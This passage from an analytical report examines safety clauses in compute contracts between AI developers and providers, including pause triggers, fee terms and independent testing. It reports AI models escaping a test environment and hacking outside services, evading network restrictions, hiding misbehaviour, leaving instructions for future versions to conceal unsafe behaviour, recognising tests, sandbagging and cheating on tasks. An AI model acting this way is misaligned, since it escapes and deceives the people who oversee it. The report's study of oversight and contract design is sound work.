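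Enforceable promises make the biggest difference. Stafford and Trager object to a lump sum because the laggard can take it and keep racing, but they note that this changes if some authority can enforce the contract. A developer can therefore pay its provider to accept the 20% false-alarm rate in the simple model, and the provider can't keep the money and ignore the condition. The companies don't need to exchange technology to keep each other honest, although they might still want to. One alternative Stafford and Trager mention is for the leader to let the laggard use its technology without learning how it works, for example by hosting it. OpenAI's agreement to supply its models to SpaceX's coding tool resembles this in form, but nothing public suggests that SpaceX gave up any research in return.

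Han and colleagues' penalty fits a compute contract well. In their model, the punisher slows the offender down and loses some speed itself. Similarly, a provider that suspends capacity slows the developer down and loses income if the fees stop. Their assumption that companies learn by copying successful strategies from a large population is less plausible for frontier AI. They simulate 100 developers, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, and each can negotiate its terms with a particular partner in mind.

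The racing models are of little use where the provider does not develop AI, as with CoreWeave, because such a provider has no lead to protect and gains nothing from slowing its tenant down. The simple model of gains and costs fits better. It also suggests why the provider might have little enthusiasm for a safety condition, since it would bear part of the cost of every suspension but only a small part of the loss from an accident.

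A contract may also need to change over time. In Gan's model of a pause between countries, growing compute lets a secret programme catch up with the frozen frontier sooner, so the other countries have less time to respond. In one example, cooperation holds until about month 19. Verified safety research on both sides extends this to about month 25, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to about month 32. These figures come from an invented example about governments and do not carry over to companies. But SpaceX's agreements with Anthropic run into 2029, and a test or monitoring plan that was adequate at signing could easily be out of date by then. A long compute contract would need a date on which the parties review both.

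Other developers are the hardest part to fit into the analysis. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on whichever firm is further ahead, so it stops growing if both pause. If SpaceX and Anthropic both paused today, however, OpenAI and Google could carry on. The two companies would avoid accidents with their own models, but an accident at another developer could still hurt the whole industry, including them, and they would lose customers while they were paused. In the simple model, this raises the cost of stopping and lowers the loss that stopping avoids, so some conditions that look worthwhile when other developers are left out would no longer be worth signing.

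## What changes when both parties hold the same right to stop?

A symmetric right to stop protects both parties equally only if they would lose about as much by stopping. In a compute contract they often wouldn't, because one party can replace the other sooner. If each party may also decide for itself when the right applies, both can still prefer the contract to one without a safety condition, but they may lose most of the value of an objective trigger. A right to pause is also worth much less to the developer if it has to keep paying for the processors.

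### Equal wording, unequal effects

Suppose a provider and a developer can each end a compute contract on 90 days' notice. The developer needs nine months to find other processors and move its models to them, while the provider needs one month to find another customer. If the provider gives notice, the developer spends six months without the capacity, but if the developer gives notice, the provider can sign a new customer before the developer leaves.

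The size of this gap depends on each party's alternatives. A developer with several suppliers can move its most important work first and let its research wait. A provider with a queue of customers loses little when one leaves. Mayer Brown points out that the shortage of compute is not permanent. An exit right that favours the provider at signing could therefore favour the developer three years later.

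Each party also spends money that it cannot recover if the contract ends. The provider pays for a building, a power connection and chips that lose value as newer ones arrive. The developer pays engineers to adapt its software and makes promises to its own customers. The provider usually risks less than its total spending because it can rent ordinary chips to another customer, but it risks more if it has built the site to one developer's design.

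A provider that trains its own models may be keen to stop, because some of the developer's customers may switch to those models during a suspension. In the earlier model, stopping cost the provider 5, and it gained from the condition only while the false-alarm rate was below about 8%. If it won customers worth 3 whenever the developer stopped, its net cost would fall to 2, and it would gain at false-alarm rates up to about 27%. If those customers were worth more than 5, it would profit from every false alarm. A rival's support for a strict test is therefore weak evidence that the test is good.

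The parties could make the effects of stopping more equal by setting unequal notice periods, such as nine months for the provider and one month for the developer. This would work for ordinary commercial exits, but nine months is too long to wait in an emergency. The parties could therefore add an immediate right to suspend only the dangerous model, so that the developer could use the rest of the capacity for other work.

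### How hold-up works

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) gives the classic account of hold-up. In its example, a printer installs a press for a publisher and charges $5,500 a day, just enough to cover the cost of buying and running the press. The next-best customer would pay $3,500. Once the press is installed, the publisher can cut its offer to just above $3,500 and the printer will still accept. The $2,000 difference is an appropriable quasi-rent, meaning income that an asset's owner can earn only from its current customer, which the customer can therefore threaten to take away. A printer who foresees this threat may never buy the press.

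In this example, the customer holds up the owner of the machine. In a compute contract, either party could hold up the other, depending on whether processors or tenants are harder to find. Mayer Brown describes a similar danger in acquisitions of AI companies. If the company's compute contract lets the provider block the sale at its sole discretion, the provider "may seek concessions as the price of cooperation". A safety right that the provider could use at its sole discretion would give it that kind of bargaining power at any time.

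Long-term contracts can protect against hold-up, but they can also cause it. The main case in *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership* (Klein 1988) is General Motors' ten-year agreement to buy car bodies from Fisher Body. On Klein's account, the agreement protected Fisher's investment, but when demand for closed cars rose sharply, Fisher could exploit the same terms at General Motors' expense. Other economists, including Ronald Coase, later disputed this history, but the mechanism is still plausible for a safety condition. A provider might ask for a broad right to stop because it fears an accident, then find during a shortage that the clause lets it escape a price it regrets.

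*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990), by Oliver Hart and John Moore, treats ownership of an asset as the right to exclude other people from it. Because the parties cannot write a contract that covers every future event, they bargain again later. A party that the owner can shut out bargains from a weaker position and, knowing this in advance, invests less at the start.

Suppose a developer could spend 6 on adapting its software to a provider's chips, which would make the contract worth 10 more. If its capacity and price are secure, the developer keeps the whole 10 and does the work. Now suppose the provider can threaten to stop, and the two then split the extra value equally, as in the two-party case of Hart and Moore's model. The developer would get back only 5, so it won't do the work, and together the companies miss a gain of 4.

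When both parties have discretion, the provider has the same worry. It may decide against installing special cooling equipment if its tenant can leave by claiming that a model is dangerous. Some of this caution is good for safety, though, because a developer that keeps its software easy to move will cope better with an emergency cut-off.

### What a second discretionary right is worth

In the base case of the earlier model, where an agreed test sets the trigger, the developer gains 3.41 and the provider gains 0.305. That calculation assumed nobody misuses the right. Now suppose the provider alone decides whether the trigger has occurred, and there is a 10% chance it will abuse this power, perhaps by cutting off capacity until the developer accepts a higher price. The provider gains 10 from the abuse and the developer loses 40. The difference of 30 is lost to both, for example because customers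 leave during the interruption.

On average, the developer loses 4 and the provider gains 1 from the provider's discretion. The condition now leaves the developer 0.59 worse off, so the developer would refuse it.

Suppose the developer gets the same discretion, and there is a 10% chance that it will invent a danger to escape fees it no longer wants to pay. Doing so would earn it 7 and cost the provider 9.

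| Who decides that the trigger has occurred | Developer's gain | Provider's gain | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agreed test | 3.41 | 0.305 | 3.715 |
| The provider alone | −0.59 | 1.305 | 0.715 |
| Either party | 0.11 | 0.405 | 0.515 |

When both parties have discretion, both gain, so they may well sign and call the clause fair. But their combined payoff is 0.515, down from 0.715 when only the provider has discretion, because the developer's discretion lowers the provider's payoff by 0.9 and raises the developer's by only 0.7. If only the provider had discretion and it paid the developer 0.7, the developer would still end up with 0.11, while the provider would have 0.605 instead of 0.405.

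An agreed test does far better than either arrangement. Together the parties gain about seven times as much as they do when both have discretion. The provider, however, gains 0.305 instead of 0.405, so it will prefer the test only if the developer pays it more than 0.1. The developer can easily afford this because it gains 3.30 from the change. If negotiations begin from a draft that gives discretion to the provider alone, the provider would want more than 1 to give it up, so it has a good reason to put "sole discretion" in the first draft.

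The threat of retaliation, which people sometimes cite in defence of symmetric rights, deters abuse only if retaliation would cost the abuser more than the abuse earns. With these numbers it wouldn't deter the provider, which would gain 10 from its abuse and lose 9 even if the developer always retaliated. It might where one tenant supplies a third of the provider's revenue.

The developer's small gain is also sensitive to the chance that each party abuses its discretion. The developer would gain 1.76 if that chance were 5%, but lose 0.22 if it were 11%. The advantage of the agreed test is more robust, though it would disappear if running the test cost 3.2 more than letting the parties judge for themselves.

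People outside the contract, however, get the same protection from all three versions if the companies sign and the parties act on real dangers equally often under each. They would rather have a wasteful clause that both companies accept than a well-designed one that the provider refuses.

### The same duty to be safe

Two companies can have the same right to leave a contract without having the same duty to be safe. For example, SpaceX and Anthropic could have identical exit rights under a contract that required safety tests only for Claude. But SpaceX also trains models, as do Google, Amazon and Microsoft, so Anthropic's contract with any of them could require the same tests for both parties' models.

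The contract would need to define carefully what happens when a model fails the test. Suppose the test found that SpaceX's Grok was dangerous. If Anthropic's only remedy were to leave, that would free thousands of processors on which SpaceX could run Grok. A shared safety duty would therefore have to require SpaceX to suspend Grok wherever it was running. If SpaceX refused, Anthropic could be entitled to lower fees or to leave without the usual notice.

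When both companies face the same test, each also has less reason to demand one that is too sensitive, because false alarms would affect its own models too. A fixed limit on capability would still stop the leading company first, perhaps a year before the other. A rule requiring certain safeguards for any model above a stated capability is fairer, because either company can continue by building them. Even then, a company that sells only AI models would lose more from a failed test than one that also earns rent from data centres.

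CoreWeave does not train frontier models, so this symmetry would mean little in its contracts. It could instead take on duties that match the harm a provider can do, such as protecting its tenants' model weights from theft, reporting break-ins quickly and proving that it can shut machines down on request. Each party would then have different duties, based on the risks it creates and has to control.

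### OpenAI's two pauses

A developer can pause its own work without anyone's permission, and OpenAI did so twice in 2026. The first pause followed a July incident in which its models escaped from a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI halted frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access, then decided task by task what could resume.

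OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful behaviour) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported these details on 18 August, when the company's largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted a large run on 28 August after putting new security requirements in place.

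The second pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and done more security tests. OpenAI decided never to resume training the model involved. It resumed training its other frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

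OpenAI's accounts of the pauses don't mention its compute contracts, and it hasn't published what it paid for capacity it left idle. The sums could be large. According to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI told investors in July that it expected to spend $856 billion on compute, up from about $600 billion in February. These are spending plans, so they don't show how much OpenAI would owe for capacity it didn't use. For comparison, if Anthropic left all its SpaceX capacity idle for 11 days, the fees for that period would be about $1.1 billion at the full rate.

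Under take-or-pay terms, a developer owes the same fees whether it pauses or keeps training, so the fees are not strictly a penalty for pausing. A developer that pauses does lose the work the processors would have done, and stopping the fees would offset part of that loss.

OpenAI probably did not leave all its processors idle. It continued smaller-scale training and evaluations in August, and before resuming in October it used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its research systems. Safety work can use a lot of compute. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the inference compute (the compute used to run models) that it monitored. A developer that can move processors from training to monitoring or security tests gets some value from the fees it owes during a pause. A developer that has rented a whole site for a single huge training run may find it harder to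 move processors to other work.

The two pauses are some evidence that a developer will stop without any promise of relief from fees. But both were short, covered only part of OpenAI's work, and came after something had gone wrong. OpenAI wrote, without giving a figure, that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". A six-month pause in response to a worrying test result, before any accident, would be much harder to justify to investors.

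Fee relief would also do nothing about competitors that carry on. In August, Anthropic saw no need to pause, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic had once promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, but it rolled back this promise in February (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

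### Who should pay for idle processors?

Suppose a developer pays 100 a month for capacity and pauses for one month. Halfway through the pause, another tenant takes the capacity at 70 a month, paying 35 in total. An extra month at the end of the contract would be worth 60, because the chips would be older by then. The table shows how four terms would divide the cost of the unused capacity, excluding power bills and the developer's lost sales.

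| Contract term | Cost to developer | Cost to provider |
|---|---|---|
| Fees continue | 100 | 0 |
| Fees stop | 0 | 100, or 65 if it lets the machines to the new tenant |
| Fees continue, but the developer may resell the capacity | 65 | 0 |
| Fees continue, and the provider adds a month at the end | 40 | 60 |

Stopping the fees helps the developer most, but it also changes when each party wants to stop. In the earlier model, moving 3 units of cost to the provider would lower the chance of danger at which the developer wants to stop from 10% to 7%, and raise the provider's from 33% to 53%. The provider would then have good reason to dispute the trigger, particularly if it had borrowed to buy the processors and needed the rent to repay the loan.

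The developer could call a pause a safety measure when it was only short of customers. Requiring an independent finding of danger would guard against this, as would a waiting period during which the developer kept paying. But a two-week waiting period would have given OpenAI no relief for its two-week halt in reinforcement learning or its 11-day pause in September, although the large run it held back for longer might have qualified.

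Resale would set a market price for the idle capacity, and the provider would still receive its full fee. However, Mayer Brown notes that compute contracts often require the provider's written consent before a customer transfers its rights, and that some bar transfers to the provider's competitors, who may be among the few companies that could use so much capacity. The developer would need to obtain permission to resell before any pause began, and even then it could hardly find a tenant, agree terms and install new software within 11 days.

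Resale may also move the danger without reducing it. If the developer paused because its model had failed a test, it could resell the capacity to another company whose model would fail too. The parties could allow resale only to companies whose models had passed the same test, though this would leave even fewer buyers.

Adding the lost time to the end of the contract is probably the most practical remedy for a short pause. The developer keeps paying the provider during the pause and gets the computing time later. This works less well for a long pause, because the developer would be paying today's prices for processors that might be close to obsolete by the time it used them.

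For a pause of several months, it seems better to stop the fees after a waiting period and to require the provider to look for another tenant. CoreWeave's two contracts already contain parts of this arrangement. Meta's includes a credit for re-let servers, and OpenAI's stops the fees during most suspensions. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it asked CoreWeave for a suspension during either pause.

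### A safety exit in a drug agreement

Aduro Biotech and Novartis' *Collaboration and License Agreement* (2015), which Aduro filed with the SEC, covers the joint development of medicines that act on STING, a protein involved in immune responses. Either company may end the agreement for one product, or one medical use of a product, because of a "bona fide serious safety issue". The company ending it must believe in good faith that continuing is inadvisable for scientific, regulatory or ethical reasons. Two joint committees must first consider the issue carefully, but the clause doesn't require them to agree.

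After a safety exit, Novartis loses its licence to the product and must stop developing and selling it. It still owes Aduro any payments already due, but nothing for milestones the product reaches later. The companies continue their work on other products.

The rest of the agreement is less equal. Only Novartis may terminate for convenience, and it must wait three years, give 180 days' notice and leave the whole agreement. It must also help Aduro carry on, for example by handing over its data and regulatory filings for the products. A safety exit has no waiting period, fixed notice period or handover duties, and it lets Novartis drop one product while keeping the others. The lack of handover duties makes sense if the product is dangerous, but these easier terms give Novartis a reason to describe a commercial decision as a safety concern.

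The agreement therefore resembles the version of the example in which either party may decide that the trigger has occurred. The good-faith requirement limits abuse, and the committees' discussions would create a record that the other company could use in a dispute. Profit sharing probably helps even more, because both companies would lose money if one of them stopped a successful medicine without good reason. They agreed to split profits from the United States equally, while Aduro would receive 45% and Novartis 55% in Japan and certain European countries.

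A compute provider usually has no comparable share in its tenant's models. It also does not help develop them, so unlike a partner in a drug trial, it may have no test results of its own to judge. When drug companies argue about a serious safety issue, they can refer to established rules for clinical trials and regulatory approval. Providers and developers have much less agreed evidence to rely on.

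The drug clause also ends a product's development, whereas an AI developer may be able to repair a model and want to resume within weeks. The exit for a single product would be useful in a compute contract, since a provider could stop one model without cutting off all of the developer's work. The committees would be harder to copy, because a model that is attacking other companies' networks could do great damage while the two committees deliberate. The parties would need to suspend it before the first meeting.

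## What can serve as the trigger, and who should run the test?

To suspend a model under a contract, a party has to show that the model is dangerous by a standard both parties accepted in advance. The best standard for a compute contract is probably two test results, one showing that the model has a dangerous capability and one showing that its safeguards fail to contain it. Neither company should run the test alone, because each stands to gain or lose money from the result. Independent testers gained much better access to frontier models in 2026, but the testers' published terms give compute providers no right to act on the results.

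### Five possible triggers

| Trigger | Clarity | Speed | Openness to abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured capability | High, if the contract fixes the test and the pass mark | Days or weeks, and before anyone suffers harm | Moderate: the developer can train its model for the test |
| Missing safeguard | High for whether a safeguard exists, lower for how well it works | Days | Moderate: the developer can improve its safeguards just for the inspection |
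| Serious incident | High for the damage, lower for its cause | Only after the harm | Moderate: the developer can hide the incident or report it late |
| Regulator's order | High | Often slow to arrive, then immediate | Low for the parties, but a government may have political motives |
| One party's judgement | Low | Immediate | High |

A capability trigger can take effect before any harm occurs, but a capable model may be fairly safe with good safeguards. Capabilities also rise so fast that every leading model may soon reach a limit that seems far off at signing.

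Incidents are easier to recognise, and some developers have already put numbers on the harm they most want to prevent. xAI's safety policy refers to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI's to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Either threshold would be a bad trigger, because the suspension would come after the disaster. A contract could use a smaller event, such as a model breaking into an outsider's computers, but the provider would have to rely on the developer to find and report it. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, warned in October 2026 that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour.

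A regulator's order is hard to fake, and CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI already treats one as a ground for suspension, but the regulator needs the power to issue it. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests by American and British government institutes under voluntary agreements. The American institute found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and combined them into an attack that worked about half the time. A contract could make a finding like this the trigger, with no order required, though a developer might then be less willing to let the institute test its systems.

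One party's judgement is the only trigger fast enough to respond to an attack already under way, but it is also the most likely to lead to hold-up. A sensible compromise would let a party suspend one model on its own judgement for a few days while an independent tester checks whether the suspension was justified.

### Rewriting "harms humanity"

A contract clause based on Musk's reservation about Claude might read "if the Model harms humanity", but no tester could apply it. The wording doesn't specify how much harm counts, whether helping a criminal is enough, or whether the provider has to wait until the harm has happened.

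METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), sample text for developers that METR does not present as an ideal policy, includes something more testable. Its cyber threshold is the point at which a model can solve, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. With a second part about safeguards, the clause might read:

> The Provider may suspend the capacity that runs the Model if the Tester finds that (a) without its safeguards, the Model solves at least half of the agreed eight-hour hacking tasks, and (b) at least 1% of the agreed attempts to defeat its safeguards succeed.

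The second part is essential. The eight-hour figure dates from 2025, and the strongest models may well have passed it since, so part (a) alone might let the provider suspend any frontier model whenever it liked.

The new clause is much narrower than the original. It covers hacking but not pathogens, manipulation of voters or a model that resists being shut down. The parties can add tests for these, but they can't add tests for dangers they haven't thought of. The clause also depends only on test results. If a model solved 45% of the tasks and criminals still used it to shut down a hospital, the provider would have no right to act. Small harms that add up over millions of users wouldn't be covered either.

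An incident clause would cover the hospital. To cover unforeseen dangers, the parties could keep a general clause and let an independent panel apply it, though neither company could predict the panel's decisions.

### Why safety frameworks do not transfer directly

Developers have already written safety thresholds for their own use. A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. Of the twelve frameworks in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine contain capability thresholds. Their definitions differ, even for the same danger. These are four companies' terms for biological and similar weapons:

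| Company | Whom the model would help | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with basic technical backgrounds | No baseline in the definition |
| OpenAI ("High") | Novices making known threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | The harm expected without generative AI |
| Meta | Varies by scenario, from low-skilled groups to experts | Whether the AI "uniquely" enables the threat |

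A new model might help a novice a great deal, but no more than a competitor's existing model does. It could then cross OpenAI's threshold but not Meta's. If a contract required each of two developers to stop at its own threshold, one might have to suspend a model while the other kept selling an equally dangerous one.

The frameworks also leave companies a lot of freedom once they reach a threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the same twelve companies' policies on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it never mentioned and 100% if it met the highest standard. Two researchers divided the initial scoring, and two others checked it for consistency. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with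 a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

One criterion asked whether a company had a clear policy of halting development if it could not achieve the safeguards it needed. No company scored above 50%, and eight of the twelve scored 25% or less. The four at 50% all had significant gaps:

- OpenAI promised to halt development at its critical thresholds, but did not address withdrawing a model already in use.
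- Anthropic promised to pause the training of more capable models, but was vaguer about models in use.
- Meta's promise applied only if a model "uniquely" enabled a threat.
- xAI, now part of SpaceX, wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve policies. The eight exclude xAI's policy and include those of five companies that Stelling and colleagues scored at 25% or less. METR recorded whether a policy had such a condition, while Stelling and colleagues judged how clear and binding it was. But if specialists can read the same policies so differently, a provider could hardly be sure what a developer had promised.

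Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, which helped G42 write its framework, and they acknowledge that their scoring involves judgement. They also assessed only the documents, so a company may behave better or worse than its score. This last limitation matters less for a contract, where a party can usually enforce only what the other has agreed to in writing.

OpenAI and Anthropic both allowed themselves to judge their safeguards partly by what competitors were doing. This common term would be particularly risky in a contract, because a developer could loosen its safeguards in response to the carelessness of another company that never signed the contract.

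### Should a contract fix the version?

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, removed the company's promise to pause even if nobody else did. Stelling and colleagues, who had scored version 2.2, note that Anthropic explained its reasons at length, whereas xAI's August 2025 revision replaced "would" with "may" in several places without a clear justification.

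If a compute contract signed in January 2026 had relied on "the Developer's safety policy, as amended", the promise to pause would have disappeared a month later without the provider's agreement, however good Anthropic's reasons for the change may have been.

Tying the contract to version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy would have kept the promise, but that version didn't define the safeguards Anthropic would need at ASL-4, the next level in its scheme. The contract would therefore have lacked a safeguard standard for more capable models, when the provider needed one most.

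It would be better to copy the thresholds into the contract and set a date for reviewing them, with the old text staying in force until both parties agree on a replacement. The parties should make this explicit in the contract, given the argument over whether OpenAI's defence contract locked in the law and policy of the day. The developer could still adopt stricter rules at any time. However, either party could block a sensible update to improve its bargaining position, and a developer might have to pause under a standard that the rest of the industry had abandoned.

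Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks. A developer could therefore have to follow its current policy under state law and an older threshold under its contract. It could usually comply with both by following the stricter one.

### A shared test, step by step

The parties first name the version to be tested. METR received two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the final one and a "railfree" one, which presumably lacked the usual safeguards (METR, 2026). The clause above needs both, since part (a) measures what the model can do without safeguards and part (b) measures how well the safeguards work. The contract must also state when a new version needs a new test. METR's sample framework calls for lighter tests at each doubling of effective compute, after each later phase of training and before the model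 receives new tools. Models on the market generally get a full assessment at least every six months.

Under METR's sample framework, outside evaluators get access to the most capable version of the model and to its reasoning traces, the text it writes as it works through a problem. The developer needs to provide enough computing power for the test. The provider doesn't need this access itself, particularly if it is a competitor.

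The parties then agree on elicitation, the effort the tester makes to get the model's best performance, because a weak effort can make a dangerous model look harmless. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) points out that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, an approach that would badly underestimate a model that can run programs and work alone for hours. The contract could set a minimum number of expert hours, a computing budget and a list of tools. If the test covers both companies' models, the minimum should be the same for each.

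The pass mark in the example, a score below half, still leaves room for argument because a model may cheat, for example by finding the answers instead of solving the task. METR reported that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. If the tester counts a cheated task as unsolved, the model looks less capable and therefore safer, although cheating may itself be a bad sign. The parties should agree on how to score cheating before they know which model the rule will help.

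Repeat runs matter because a short test is unreliable. If each task is an independent trial, a model that solves 40% of such tasks in the long run, and so ought to pass, would still fail a 20-task test about 24% of the time. A model that solves 60% ought to fail but would pass about 13% of the time. With 100 tasks, these error rates drop to about 3% and 2%. Running the same 20 tasks five times would help less, because those tasks might be unusually hard or easy.

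The contract also has to limit retakes. If a developer could run the 20-task test three times and keep the best result, the model with a true rate of 60% would have about a one-in-three chance of passing.

Testing safeguards takes more attempts. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of attacks succeed, a tester needs 299 attempts with no successes, or 473 if one succeeds. These figures assume the attempts are a random sample of the agreed attacks. Real attackers look for one method that works and reuse it, so the test would probably be too lenient.

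Confidentiality is easier to arrange for a contract than for a public report, because the provider needs to know only whether the model passed, failed or could not be properly tested. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's post. If the tester needed similar approval to inform the provider, the developer could delay a bad result. The tester should therefore notify the provider and the developer directly, and the developer should be able to remove technical secrets but not the result.

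A developer's own assessment isn't enough to decide whether the trigger has been met. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey that METR considered weak evidence. The developer and provider could instead choose a tester together, split the fee, and send disputed results to a panel like the one Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on in 2025. They also need a rule for inconclusive tests. If the developer must hold a passing report to keep its capacity, it bears the risk that a test cannot be completed, whereas the clause above puts that risk on the provider.

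### When competitors test each other

OpenAI and Anthropic tried a different approach in 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. They looked for problems including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), self-preservation, help with misuse and abilities that could undermine safety testing. Both relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. The companies published the results on 27 August, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* summarises them.

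Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, were at least as well aligned as its own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed some worrying behaviour, especially around misuse, and both companies' models were somewhat sycophantic. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models were good at following instructions in the right order of priority and at recognising their own uncertainty. They did less well against jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. On tests for scheming, where a model secretly works against its developer or users, they did especially well or especially badly, depending on the test.

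The exercise showed that competitors can give each other enough access to find real weaknesses. But each company used its own tests, so it did not produce a shared standard. The companies also ran the tests after releasing the models, and by the time they published the results, both had released newer models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

The results also had no financial consequences. If a failed test could cut off a competitor's compute, the tester would have a reason to be harsh and the tested company a reason to give as little access as possible. Competitors could still propose tasks, with a third party choosing which to use and judging the results.

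METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an arrangement closer to what a contract needs. In the same month, METR assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. Google supplies compute to Anthropic, so both parties to an important compute contract have already accepted the same outside evaluator. But this was only a pilot, and it is much easier for a company to agree to an assessment than to agree to lose capacity if the results are bad.

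### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Embedded evaluators could see problems that a test of the finished model would miss, such as a training method that rewards deception.

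Anthropic has made more progress. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom, and those at the lowest of three levels need approval to publish.

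OpenAI had run a smaller pilot from 21 July to 11 August, with one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that both researchers had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors for a new programme.

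| Evaluator and company | Subject | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Four months; OpenAI selects the staff it can speak to |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
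| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Critics think OpenAI's programme falls well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages and only two seemed able to talk to employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors examine. OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

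The more serious gap for a compute provider is that, as thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. A provider relying on those commitments would need that check, and would need the result by a fixed date, whereas an evaluator doing open-ended research may reasonably take months.

Some of Apollo's terms would be useful in a contract. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can disclose any refusal to confirm. A contract could go further and count the test as inconclusive if the developer refuses to confirm an important point.

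A tester's independence also depends on its financial ties. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay directly for evaluations by Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already runs a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. A compute contract should apply that rule to both parties, because a tester that depends on the compute provider for work is as unsuitable as one that depends on the developer.

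### Models that recognise tests

A test is less informative if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that, in Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI, awareness of evaluation and oversight affected how models behaved. It also reports that models could increasingly favour what the grader wanted over what the user had asked for as reinforcement learning went on. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI published a finding that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions during training for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

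A failed test is more reliable evidence than a passed one. A model that breaks into a system during a test has shown that it can do so, but one that behaves perfectly may be safe or may have recognised the test. A model may also deliberately perform below its ability on capability tests, which researchers call sandbagging. A right to suspend after a failed test therefore remains useful, but a requirement to hold a passing report gives less protection than it seems to.

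Testers can reduce the problem by examining records of a model's ordinary work, where it has less reason to expect a test, and by reading its reasoning for signs that it has noticed one. Apollo will look at records of internal use at OpenAI and study whether its staff could detect reasoning about subversion. A model might still recognise a test without mentioning it.

A contract could require the tester to report how often it found such signs, and treat the result as inconclusive if the rate exceeded an agreed limit. But if inconclusive results also led to suspension, there would be more false alarms.

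### Tests that cause harm

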